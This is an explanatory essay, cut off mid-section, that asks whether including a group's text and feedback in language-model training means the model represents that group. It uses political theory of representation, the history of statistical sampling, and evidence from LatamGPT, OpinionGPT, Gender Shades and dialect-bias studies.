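# Does representing a group in training data mean a model represents that group's interests?

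## The claim, and the senses of "represent" needed to test it

A large language model learns to produce text from people's writing and, later in its training, from people's judgments of its answers. Some communities supply a great deal of this material and others hardly any. Researchers, governments and advocacy groups often urge AI developers to make their data and feedback "representative" of the people a model affects, and developers who follow that advice sometimes announce that their model represents those people. They could mean that the model resembles them, acts in their interests, or has their permission to speak for them, and developers usually don't specify which. Political theorists distinguish these senses because someone can represent a group in one sense but not the others.

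LatamGPT is an open language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched in February 2026. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) reports that Spanish and Portuguese make up only 2–3% of existing models' training material. According to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), the project started from the region's lack of "cultural and linguistic representation" in AI. CENIA further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 297 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) covering 20 countries, which an alliance of more than 75 institutions helped gather. It then fine-tuned the model on examples of instructions and conversation. The LatamGPT team describes "a focus on representing the region's linguistic, cultural, and regional particularities" in the model card,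 the page that accompanies a released model; a copy is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Gabriel Boric, Chile's president at the time, made a larger claim at the launch: "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu" (AFP, *Latam-GPT*, 2026). He also spoke of "defending our identity and our right to exist", as Rivero reports. Collecting regional text is a sensible way to pursue the team's aim in the card, which is to cover local expressions and cultural references better. It is much less clear how it would give anyone a say in decisions.

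LatamGPT's team added text and written examples. A developer could go further and pay some members of an under-covered community to judge the model's answers, train the model on those judgments and on text collected from the community, and then announce that the model now represents the community.

### Where a group can enter a model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen data that shapes how it answers. A group's members can appear in the pretraining collection as authors, as a subject that other people write about, or both. The LatamGPT team lists Indigenous peoples among the topics of its regional data, alongside gastronomy, sports and mythology, but the model supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English. When the team wrote the card, it had not yet published the catalogue of sources that would show how much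 of the text about Indigenous peoples came from Indigenous writers.

Text in a group's language need not come from the group either. In February 2024, the nonprofit research lab Cohere for AI released Aya, a multilingual model that 3,000 researchers in 119 countries had worked on for a year. According to Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024), part of Aya's fine-tuning data came from machine translation of existing datasets into more than 100 languages. A translated example adds Welsh or Bemba words to the data, but nothing that a Welsh or Bemba speaker thought worth saying.

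Human judgments usually enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, the developer pays or invites people, called annotators, to rank several answers by a criterion such as harmfulness. Second, if several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the combined rankings to score any answer, including those no annotator saw. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the language model to produce answers that earn high scores.

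A community's members can take part as annotators, but the developer decides which of them stay and what they judge. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". Agreeing with the researchers' own judgments less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. If a developer used the same screen on annotators recruited from an under-covered community, it would be most likely to reject those whose views differed most from its own, even though those differences were a main reason for recruiting them.

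A group's influence on the model also depends on how the developer combines judgments. Suppose ten annotators compare two answers, seven prefer A, and the three who prefer B are the three from the community. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the reward model learns "A is better", just as it would have without those three. If the developer records that 70% chose A, the training data preserves the disagreement, but the model may still favor the majority's choice whenever it has to pick one answer. Developers can also adjust the feedback before combining it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes changing how developers select or weight feedback, because the people who volunteer to give it are not a fair cross-section of the public.

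Some developers rely less on annotators and more on written principles. In Constitutional AI, people choose the principles, and a language model judges answers by them in place of annotators. A community can influence those judgments by having a say over the principles, but not by having its members hired as annotators. Coyne describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which the principles are chosen by an outside body that is selected for being representative or for some other source of legitimacy.

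A group can also be represented in the tests used to evaluate a model. If no test covers a group, developers have no score to improve for it. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatamQA, a test of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the cultures of 20 Latin American countries. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and a sociologist checked the article categories and helped choose the style of question. The test therefore mostly covers what Wikipedia's editors thought worth an article. LatamGPT had no published scores when CENIA released its weights in June 2026, so Araujo (2026) ran an independent comparison in *Local Knowledge at a Price*.

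### Four ways of representing

Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" to mean the encoding that a system computes from its inputs. According to *Representation Fidelity* (2026), most work on learning such encodings is about compressing a digital object by keeping its most relevant features. A model could encode Chilean slang very well and still do nothing for Chileans' interests. Chasalow and Levy (2021) show in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that statisticians' meanings of "representative" range from "typical" to a proportionate match between sample and population.

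The usual starting point for the political senses of "represent" is *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin. For Pitkin, to represent is, in the simplest terms, to "make present again". Pitkin examined how people use the word and found four views of what it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lays out the question each view addresses and its standard, if any, for judging a representative. One of the four, the formalistic view, has two parts, authorization and accountability.

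| View | Question | Standard for judging the representative |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic: authorization | By what process did the representative gain its position? | None for its conduct; one can ask only whether it holds the position legitimately |
| Formalistic: accountability | Can the represented punish it, and does it respond to them and justify its acts? | None for its conduct; one can ask only whether they can sanction it or whether it has been responsive |
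| Descriptive | Does the representative look like the represented, or share their interests or experiences? | How accurate the resemblance is |
| Symbolic | What response does the representative evoke in the represented? | How far the represented accept it |
| Substantive | Does the representative advance policies that serve the represented? | How far the outcomes serve their best interests |

Training data bear most directly on the descriptive view, in which a representative stands for others "by being sufficiently like them", as Pitkin puts it. On this view, LatamGPT represents Latin Americans to the extent that it resembles them, which means using their expressions, getting their dishes and festivals right, and giving the answers they would give in roughly the same proportions. Chasalow and Levy note the similarity to a statistical sample.

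Boric's remark about identity belongs to the symbolic view. On this view, the standard is whether people accept the model as a symbol, so LatamGPT could succeed among people who never use it or fail even if its Spanish is excellent. A poor benchmark score wouldn't refute someone who values the model as a sign that the region can build such things.

Substantive representation depends on what a representative does. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, complained that a large foreign model asked for a classroom example "will probably talk about George Washington". Whether a Chilean pupil gets a useful lesson is a question of substantive representation. Some theorists judge such representation by what people say they want, and others by an objective standard of their good. Theorists have also long disagreed about whether a representative should follow instructions or use its own judgment.

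On the formalistic view, representation depends on authorization and accountability, not conduct. An elected official who governs badly still holds the office. Authorization is the process that put the official there. Accountability, as the political scientist Jane Mansbridge has pointed out, covers both giving the represented an explanation and being open to punishment by them. For LatamGPT, the questions are who appointed CENIA, to do what, and what a dissatisfied Bolivian could do about it. The partner institutions agreed to help supply data, but whether their agreement commits anyone else in their countries depends on what those people had authorized the institutions to do.

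Pitkin never explained how the four views fit together, and thought that they could make contradictory demands on the same representative. Pitkin suggested that some quarrels over representatives persist because people judge a claim that belongs to one view by the standard of another, and that saying which view is meant would settle part of the quarrel. The advice applies well to AI. If LatamGPT identifies more regional dishes than its rivals, that is evidence of resemblance, but no score, however high, would be evidence that CENIA is entitled to speak for the region.

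### The inference in four steps

The developer who adds a community's text and annotators, and then announces that the model represents the community, seldom spells out an argument. The strongest version of the announcement needs one, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The group is present in the data.
2. The model therefore learns the group's features and views.
3. The model therefore behaves in the group's interests.
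4. The model, or its developer, therefore has standing to speak or decide for the group.

The argument moves from descriptive representation to substantive representation, and then to authorization. Each step needs support that the previous claim does not provide. The later claims can also be true without the earlier ones. For example, a charity may serve people it does not resemble, and a village may appoint a lawyer from the city. So a developer can still serve a group it has little data on, and excellent data alone does not show that a developer serves the group.

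A group can lack presence in training data even when the data seem plentiful. ChatGPT answers fluently in te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Pam (2026) reposted as *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*. It produces the standardized form that schools teach and national television broadcasts. A developer could collect a lot of text in that form and still have almost nothing from people whose speech differs from it.

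A model can fail to learn much about a group even when its training data includes that group. Araujo compared LatamGPT with Llama 3.1 70B, the model CENIA started from, on CHOCLO, a test of Latin American cultural knowledge that CENIA also produced. A language model acting as judge accepted 39.5% of LatamGPT's answers and 37.6% of Llama's. Two newer and smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, scored 31.3% and 27.1%. Araujo takes this as a sign that a model cannot use reasoning to work out local facts missing from its training data. That is probably right, but Llama beat both newer models without CENIA's corpus, so most of LatamGPT's lead over them existed before the regional training, which added about two percentage points.

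Karmim and colleagues found something similar with PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish. It correctly answered 82.0% of their Spanish-language questions about Latin America. On the same questions, the general-purpose GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.5% and Mistral-medium scored 83.9%, so regional specialization brought no clear advantage. Every model they tested, including PatagonIA (86.9%), did better on questions about Spain, but those questions may simply be easier.

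Views are harder to learn than facts, and harder to check, because a model can be right about the population overall while being wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model predicts the reverse, 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The true overall share of yes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the model's is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A test that compares only the overall shares finds a perfect match, although the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

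Testing each group separately removes that problem, but a model can match a group's percentages on every question and still miss which opinions go together. Those connections are part of a group's outlook, for instance whether its religious members are also the ones who distrust the government. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on data from different demographic groups, with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. OpinionGPT came closer to the groups' shares of answers on single questions than a second model prompted only to answer as a member of each group. It did worse at reproducing which opinions go together, and neither model did that well.

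Telling a model to write as a group also has weaknesses. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, had models write comments as various stakeholder groups and matched their claims to those of real commenters. The claims matched those of the assigned group at 1.04 to 1.15 times the rate expected by chance, and those of other groups at 1.03 to 1.07 times, so the persona made almost no difference to whose arguments the model produced. This shows that a group's name on the output is poor evidence that the output contains the group's views. It does not show that training on a group's comments would fail in the same way, because the experiment changed only the instructions.

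Even if a model has learned a group's features perfectly, whether it serves the group depends on what its developer and users do with that knowledge. Chasalow and Levy recount a case from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black applicants the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers pointed to the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher mortality among African Americans, as one would expect so soon after slavery and amid continuing discrimination. The data included African Americans and recorded a real difference, but the insurers used it against them and went on to argue that the difference was permanent. The same worry applies to descriptions that a language model writes. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that even an accurate portrayal of a group can help to keep it in a low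 social position.

A model can also come to resemble a group more and serve it less without anyone intending harm. LatamGPT gained its two points on local knowledge but lost ground elsewhere. It scored 78.8% on grade-school mathematics in Spanish, against 88.8% for Llama, and 45.8% on a broad Spanish-language reasoning test, against 61.5%. Araujo attributes the losses to continued pretraining, which can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Since the comparison is between finished models, CENIA's fine-tuning may also have contributed. A pupil in Lima is better off with Llama for help with fractions and slightly better off with LatamGPT for learning about a Peruvian tradition. Which matters more depends on the pupil's interests, which can't be inferred from the amount of Peruvian text in the corpus.

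Standing is a separate matter. A doctor who treats a stranger well does not gain the right to sign contracts in the patient's name. Being counted does not give people power either. Chasalow and Levy describe how the US Department of Agriculture long relied on volunteer crop reporters, whom it valued for their judgment, but later switched to random samples of farms because the volunteers' reports had proved inaccurate. The samples resembled American farming more closely, but farmers now had a smaller part in the work. They "could refuse to answer, but could not refuse to be selected", and the government used the figures mainly to plan its own interventions.

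Some of the communities that developers most want to include have objected on this ground. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Māori technologist Amber Craig warns that companies will take Māori data and sell it back to Māori people by promising to tell them about their own knowledge and ancestry. Her complaint is about who holds the data and who profits, so more accurate answers would not resolve it. In September 2026, UNESCO convened a meeting in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the meeting similarly called for a move from including Indigenous peoples to giving them real power over decisions, from the earliest stages of a system's design.

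Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organization, has made part of that a legal requirement. The IEEE Spectrum article reports that the organization built a speech-recognition system with 92% accuracy for te reo Māori and released it under a licence that permits use of the data only for the benefit of Māori people. The licence creates an obligation that adding Māori speech to a dataset could not, but it does not appoint anyone to speak for Māori.

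## What makes a dataset resemble a population

The developer's argument starts from the claim that a group is present in the data. A single blog post would make that true, so people who urge developers to include a group usually ask for data that is "representative" of it. Descriptive representation requires the data to resemble the group, but that leaves open in which respects and how closely. People answer those questions in at least four ways.

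Suppose that 5% of a country's people speak a minority language. A developer could call a collection of the country's writing representative because 5% of its documents are in that language (a proportionate match), or because it has enough such documents for a model to learn the language, whatever their share of the collection (coverage). A sociologist might call one village of speakers representative because it seems typical. A statistician might use the word for documents sampled with known probabilities, which let anyone calculate the likely error of an estimate based on them. Data can meet one of these standards and fail the rest. Five percent of a small collection may be too little to learn from, and a small random sample may include no speakers at all.

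### From a miniature to a method

The Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer argued for representative sampling at the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Many statisticians then wanted to count everyone, and Chasalow and Levy quote one who objected that calculation could not replace "the real observation of facts". Kiaer argued from his own surveys that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of the population, with its variation and extremes as well as its averages. He had chosen some people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surnames, so that nobody's preferences could affect the selection. For another survey, he used census counts to decide how many people to take from each county, picked districts to reflect the main industries, and relied on interviewers to visit rich and poor houses as well as middling ones.

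Kiaer compared the population and the sample to two barrels, one very large and one small. He thought that if scoops taken from both barrels in every direction showed practically the same mixture, a researcher could examine the small barrel more closely and draw conclusions about the unknown contents of the large one. If that were right, people could use a sample to answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting it. The developer of a general-purpose language model needs training data with a similar property, because users will ask the model about almost anything.

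In 1926, Italy was about to destroy the original sheets of its 1921 census, and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose about 15% of them to keep for future research. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages would match the nation's on seven characteristics, including the birth rate. Jerzy Neyman recounts in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) that those seven averages agreed well, but the averages of other characteristics often did not. The spread of values around the averages matched even less well, even for the seven characteristics used to choose the districts.

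Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" meant anything precise. Neyman thought one could at least define a representative *method*. Such a method lets a statistician calculate an interval for the quantity of interest from any possible sample. Whatever the population is like, these intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit chosen in advance. If the limit is 1%, in the long run at most one interval in a hundred will be wrong. Random sampling can meet this standard, but Gini and Galvani's approach could not, because it relied on a linear relationship between the unknown quantity and the characteristics they had matched. When Neyman plotted income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear.

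Neyman's guarantee applies to a sampling method over many draws, so it does little to help a researcher whose one sample is unbalanced. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) describes a large American survey of mental health whose carefully randomized core sample was 47.5% male. A fuller official survey put the population at 49.1%, so the researchers gave the men's answers extra weight. Zhao concludes that social scientists, who can rarely draw truly random samples, should call a sample representative if it is balanced on the relevant features, however they obtained it. This standard is close to Kiaer's miniature, and it again raises the problem of deciding which features are relevant.

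Developers gather most training data from text that people happened to publish or that institutions agreed to share, and nobody knows what chance any given person's words had of being included. A very large collection does not make up for this. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, asked more than 10 million people how they would vote for president and received 2.4 million replies. It predicted that Alfred Landon would win with 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%.

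Developers commonly set aside a random part of their dataset for testing. As Chasalow and Levy point out, success on that part shows that a model has learned patterns that hold across the dataset. If the dataset differs from the population, the test will not reveal the difference.

### Why no sample matches on everything

Suppose urban women, urban men, rural women and rural men each make up a quarter of a population, and a developer collects feedback from 50 urban women and 50 rural men.

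| | Urban | Rural | Total in sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Total in sample | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| Share of population | 50% | 50% | | 100% |

The sample matches the population exactly on sex and on residence, but half the population is missing from it. Suppose that 80% of rural women, and 20% of everyone else, say that the distance to a clinic is their main worry. The true population figure is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, or 35%, but the sample would put it at about 20%. The developer can't fix this by giving some answers more weight, as the mental health researchers did, because the sample contains no rural women. The developer also can't separate the effect of sex from the effect of residence, since every woman in the sample lives in a city.

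Taking 25 people from each cell would solve the problem for these two variables. If the developer then adds age in two bands, there are eight cells, and each further two-way distinction doubles the number. Ten distinctions give 1,024 cells, more than the number of people in many opinion surveys. Thirty-three give about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Long before that point, many cells hold only one person, and a sample that leaves that person out no longer matches the population. Chasalow and Levy also object that if a population contains a perfect miniature of itself, the miniature should contain a miniature too, and so on indefinitely.

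*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which compares OpinionGPT with the World Values Survey, looks for a related failure in language models. OpinionGPT is a small language model, Phi-3, with a separate set of added weights for each demographic group. Its developers trained each set on posts from a Reddit forum where members of the group answer questions, such as AskAGerman. The researchers compared OpinionGPT with two versions of Phi-3 that lacked the added weights, one instructed to answer as a member of a group and one given no such instruction. They covered ten groups, including women, Germans, liberals and people over 30, and had each version answer 193 of the survey's questions 500 times.

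On single questions, OpinionGPT did better than the instructed version for eight of the ten groups and better than plain Phi-3 for all ten. The instructed version's responses were often too concentrated on one stereotyped answer, while OpinionGPT tended to produce more disagreement within a group than there was in the survey.

The researchers then took each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose answers have no natural order, and calculated which averages rise and fall together across the ten groups. For example, groups that put more weight on family might also put more on respect for authority. They correlated the survey's whole pattern with each model's, so that 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. Two random halves of the survey's respondents scored 0.999 against each other, while OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the instructed version 0.158. When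 the researchers pooled the questions into 12 broad topics, the scores were −0.018 and 0.24. OpinionGPT had a smaller typical error on the correlations between individual questions, 0.638 against 0.679, but both errors are large because correlations run only from −1 to 1.

The test correlates group averages, not individual answers, so a model with every average exactly right would pass automatically. Because the study defines each group by one variable, it could not detect a model that does well on women and on Germans but badly on German women. The researchers acknowledge that they ignore such overlaps, and they suggest having a model fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, which would allow person-by-person comparison. They also tested only one small model, in English, and Reddit's users are younger than the general public.

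### Choosing what has to match

No dataset can match a population on every variable, so someone has to choose which ones to match. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", a group tries to assemble a congress that represents all of humanity. One member, a rancher, could represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs. The members eventually find that only the whole world could represent humanity perfectly.

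Chasalow and Levy separate two grounds for choosing the variables on which a dataset should match a population. A variable may predict what the researcher wants to know, or it may have social and political importance. Most people would leave out beard color, and a statistician can defend that by showing that it predicts nothing under study. The same reasoning would leave out a religious minority whose answers happened to match everyone else's, though its members might object that they still have a claim to inclusion. Statistics can help with prediction, but deciding which groups have a claim to inclusion is a value judgment.

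People who make these choices often don't explain them. Zhao compares the American mental health survey with similar surveys in Germany and Australia. The American team adjusted its sample for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and urban or rural residence. The German team adjusted for sex, age, marital status and employment, and the Australian team did not adjust at all. Zhao found very little reasoning behind the choices. Didier (2002), in *Sampling and Democracy*, reports much the same about the US Department of Agriculture's early surveys. Its statisticians recorded how they built their samples but almost never why they considered them representative.

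For *Middletown* (1929), a bestselling study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd wrote that they wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, so that they would not have to study both racial and cultural change at once, and they admitted that this was unusual for an American industrial city. Muncie had a growing Black population, which the Lynds left out of their results. They asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, and reported the answers without those of Black pupils. The historian Sarah Igo, whom Chasalow and Levy follow, concludes that the Lynds' typical community expressed an ideal of America more than a finding about it. Newspapers nonetheless received the book as a portrait of the country.

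The Lynds presented an unusual city as an ordinary one, but even a typical case is a poor guide to how much a population varies. Neyman made this criticism of a Bulgarian farm survey whose organizers favored villages with a mix of farms close to that of their whole region. These villages differ from one another less than villages in general do, so the sample would understate how much Bulgarian villages varied. A developer who collects only the "most typical" writing from a community similarly risks leaving out its dissenters.

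### Proportion and coverage for small groups

After choosing the groups, a developer has to decide how much data to collect from each. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a population and the developer can question 1,000 people. A proportionate sample has 20 members of the group and 980 others. For a yes-or-no question on which the group is evenly split, the 95% margin of error for 20 people is about 22 percentage points, so the developer learns very little about the group's views. If the developer instead questions 500 members of the group and 500 others, the margin for the group falls to about 4 points, while the margin for everyone else rises only from about 3 points to 4.

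If a group makes up 2% of a population but half of a sample, the sample doesn't resemble the population. When 90% of the group and 40% of everyone else say yes to a question, 41% of the population says yes (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.41), but 65% of the sample does. A survey researcher can correct the estimate by weighting each group by its true share of the population, and a developer can weight training examples in the same way. Without this weighting, a model that can't tell which group an answer came from will learn the 65% figure.

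Chasalow and Levy note that machine-learning researchers use "representation bias" both for a sample whose proportions are wrong and for one with the right proportions but too few members of a small group. The equal sample has the first defect and the proportionate sample has the second. Equal shares also depend heavily on how someone divides people into groups. A Latin American collection with equal amounts of text from each country would give Uruguay as much as Brazil, which has roughly sixty times as many people.

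Neyman had already dropped the idea that a sample must copy the population's proportions. He showed that the most precise overall estimate comes from drawing units from each part of a population in proportion to *M* × *S*, where *M* is the number of units in that part and *S* measures how much they vary. A uniform group then needs fewer interviews than its size suggests, and a varied one needs more. But *S* is different for each question. Neyman advised using simple proportions when researchers do not know in advance what they will study, because a wrong adjustment can make the estimate less precise than no adjustment would. The developer of a general-purpose model is in that position. However, Neyman's advice protects estimates for the population as a whole, and following it would still leave the developer with 20 members of the small group.

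### When better sampling replaced participation

The US Department of Agriculture's move from volunteer crop reporters to samples of farms shows what a group can lose as its data improves. In the mid-19th century, farmers wanted official figures because they believed traders published inflated harvest forecasts to push prices down before farmers sold. The department asked its volunteers to report on their own localities and encouraged the "best and most public-spirited farmers" to serve, according to Sarle (1939), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Objective Sampling in Strengthening Agricultural Statistics*. Nobody expected the volunteers to be like their neighbors. The sociologist Emmanuel Didier calls them "a sort of parliament of the entire agricultural territory", according to Bouk's review of his book *America by the Numbers*.

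The volunteers judged crop conditions and prices fairly well, but their estimates of acreage and livestock diverged increasingly from the census between 1870 and 1900. During the 1910s the department began asking them to report on their own farms instead. Volunteers who had been good judges of their neighborhood's crops now served only as examples of farmers, and they were not typical. Sarle, an economist at the department, lists farmers who seldom took part: tenants who moved often, absentee wheat growers, people with little schooling or English, and people who distrusted the inquiry. He proposed sending paid interviewers to farms that statisticians had selected by design.

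The proposal to sample farmers would have brought poorer and less settled farmers into the figures, which the old volunteer system had largely failed to do. The old system was not very democratic, since officials edited the reports and a federal board issued the estimates, but volunteers had contributed their own view of what was happening around them. Farmers in the new samples only supplied facts about their land. Chasalow and Levy quote a description of this change: "Representativity had replaced participation." A developer faces a similar choice when it recruits annotators from a community. It can look for people whom the community respects for their knowledge, or draw members at random and get a better picture of the whole.

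By the 1930s officials used the department's figures to set county quotas for cotton and wheat almost overnight, and the government divided billions of dollars in relief among the states largely on the basis of rough employment estimates. Officials could use an accurate sample to estimate what farmers in a county grew and how many had lost work, including farmers whom no interviewer had visited, so a farmer could not escape the quota by refusing to answer. Better figures might have made the quota fit the county's farms more closely, but they did not give farmers a vote on whether to have a quota or a way to appeal it.

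## What adding a group's data changes in how well a model works for it

Farmers still had reason to prefer a quota that fit their farms, and much of the demand for representative training data is similarly practical. People want speech recognition that works with their accent, or a skin-cancer detector that works on their skin, regardless of who owns the system. Adding data from a group often makes a model work better for that group, though less reliably than advocates suggest, and the improvement does not always leave the group better off.

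### How average error works against a small group

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg for most patients and 20 mg for a group that makes up 5% of them. A developer trains a model to predict the dose without any information that distinguishes the two kinds of patient. Training minimizes the model's average squared error, so the model predicts the mean dose for everyone, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5 mg. This is wrong by 0.5 mg for most patients and by 9.5 mg for the group. The model's average error still looks small because the group has few members.

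If half the patients in the training data came from the group, the model would predict 15 mg and be wrong by 5 mg for everyone. The extra data would reduce the group's error but increase the error for other patients. To predict both doses correctly, the model needs a feature that distinguishes the patients, such as a blood test result. As in a survey, the accuracy of the group's dose then depends on how many of its members are in the data, not on their share of it.

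The case for including a group's data is therefore strongest when the group's patterns differ from the majority's and the model can detect whose pattern applies. For example, a model can't learn Welsh verbs from English text, and it can easily tell the two languages apart.

The best-known evidence that systems work less well for some groups comes from computer vision. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that labeled faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The systems made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

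Existing tests would have hidden most of this. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government test set, and 86.2% of Adience, another common one. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a system could have got every one of them wrong and still scored 95.6%. *Gender Shades* is much weaker evidence about what caused the errors, because Buolamwini and Gebru examined public test sets and not the vendors' training data. They point out that default camera settings also favor lighter skin. Missing training data is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the audit did not separate its effect from that of other causes.

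For text, researchers can sometimes inspect the training data directly. Many African Americans, though not all, speak African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 open pretraining collections for it. The classifier flagged 0.007% of documents in RedPajama and 0.07% in C4, a large collection of web pages. Even these figures are probably too high, because three native speakers who checked a sample of the flagged C4 texts found features of the dialect in fewer than half.

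The native speakers judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American English in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not look like human writing, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents flagged in that version overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. Developers' filters make the shortage of African American English worse. Of 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality, 13 were more likely to discard it than the English associated with white Americans. A developer could raise the dialect's share of the data by loosening the filters, but much of the added text would be lyrics and imitation.

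### How much under-coverage explains

If missing data were the main reason models fail disadvantaged groups, removing a group from the training data should make a model much worse for it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping the group in the test data. They used seven datasets common in fairness research, of which five were tables of facts about people or places and two were collections of medical images.

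In a second experiment, they kept the group and corrupted its labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to predict. They changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's favorable labels, such as "earns over $50,000", to the unfavorable one. They left the test labels unchanged.

Their main measure was the gap in recognition rates between groups. Among people who earn over $50,000, for example, a model might correctly identify a larger share of the men than of the women. The table gives this gap in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs.

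| Task and groups compared | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favorable labels flipped | All favorable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Local crime rate, by ethnicity | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
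| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Credit risk, older and younger applicants | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, lighter and darker skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of a group changed the gap by three points at most. Removing the whole group significantly widened it in only two of the eight comparisons, income by sex and chest X-rays, and narrowed it for income by marital status. Wrong labels did far more damage. For women's incomes, flipping a fifth of the favorable labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data.

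The dose example suggests why removing a group's data often had so little effect. If a group needs the same dose as everyone else, a model can learn it from other patients. Where patterns differ, a fifth of a large group's data may be enough to learn them, which would explain why the income gap between men and women grew sharply only once no women were left in the data. Wrong labels are a different problem. If doctors had written down 10 mg for patients who needed 20 mg, more such records would have made the model more confident in the wrong dose.

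The damage also depended on proxies, which are features that reveal which group someone belongs to. Ceccon and colleagues measured these by training a second model to predict the group from the other features. It predicted patients' sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly, and label flipping did great harm there. It predicted ethnicity much less well from the employment data. A model trained on the flipped employment labels couldn't easily distinguish the affected group, so it became less likely to predict employment for white people too, and the gap grew little. Removing the most revealing features from the income data also reduced the effect of the flipped labels. So the features that let a model learn a group's true pattern also let it treat that group differently when the labels are unfair.

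The researchers then combined the two problems. With a fifth of the favorable labels flipped, leaving the group out altogether produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that exclusion helps, but they do suggest that adding badly labeled examples may achieve nothing. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labeled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, where it can help detect problems, because adding it to the training data often changes little.

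These were small prediction tasks, and some things, such as the Welsh language, can't be learned from other groups' data. The experiment also treated its original labels as correct, though they may have been unfair, because records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest. But the finding about labels applies fairly directly to language models, because a reward model learns from judgments made by people or other models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and tend to steer conversations toward mainstream English. A developer who added more of the dialect and scored it with such a reward model would be adding examples with biased labels.

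### Prejudice in models that understand the dialect

A few words of dialect can suggest a speaker's race without anyone mentioning it. In the 1960s, psychologists studied reactions to dialect with the "matched guise" method, in which listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standard American English and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to descriptions of the writer. One set paired tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". A second set used unrelated tweets, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things.

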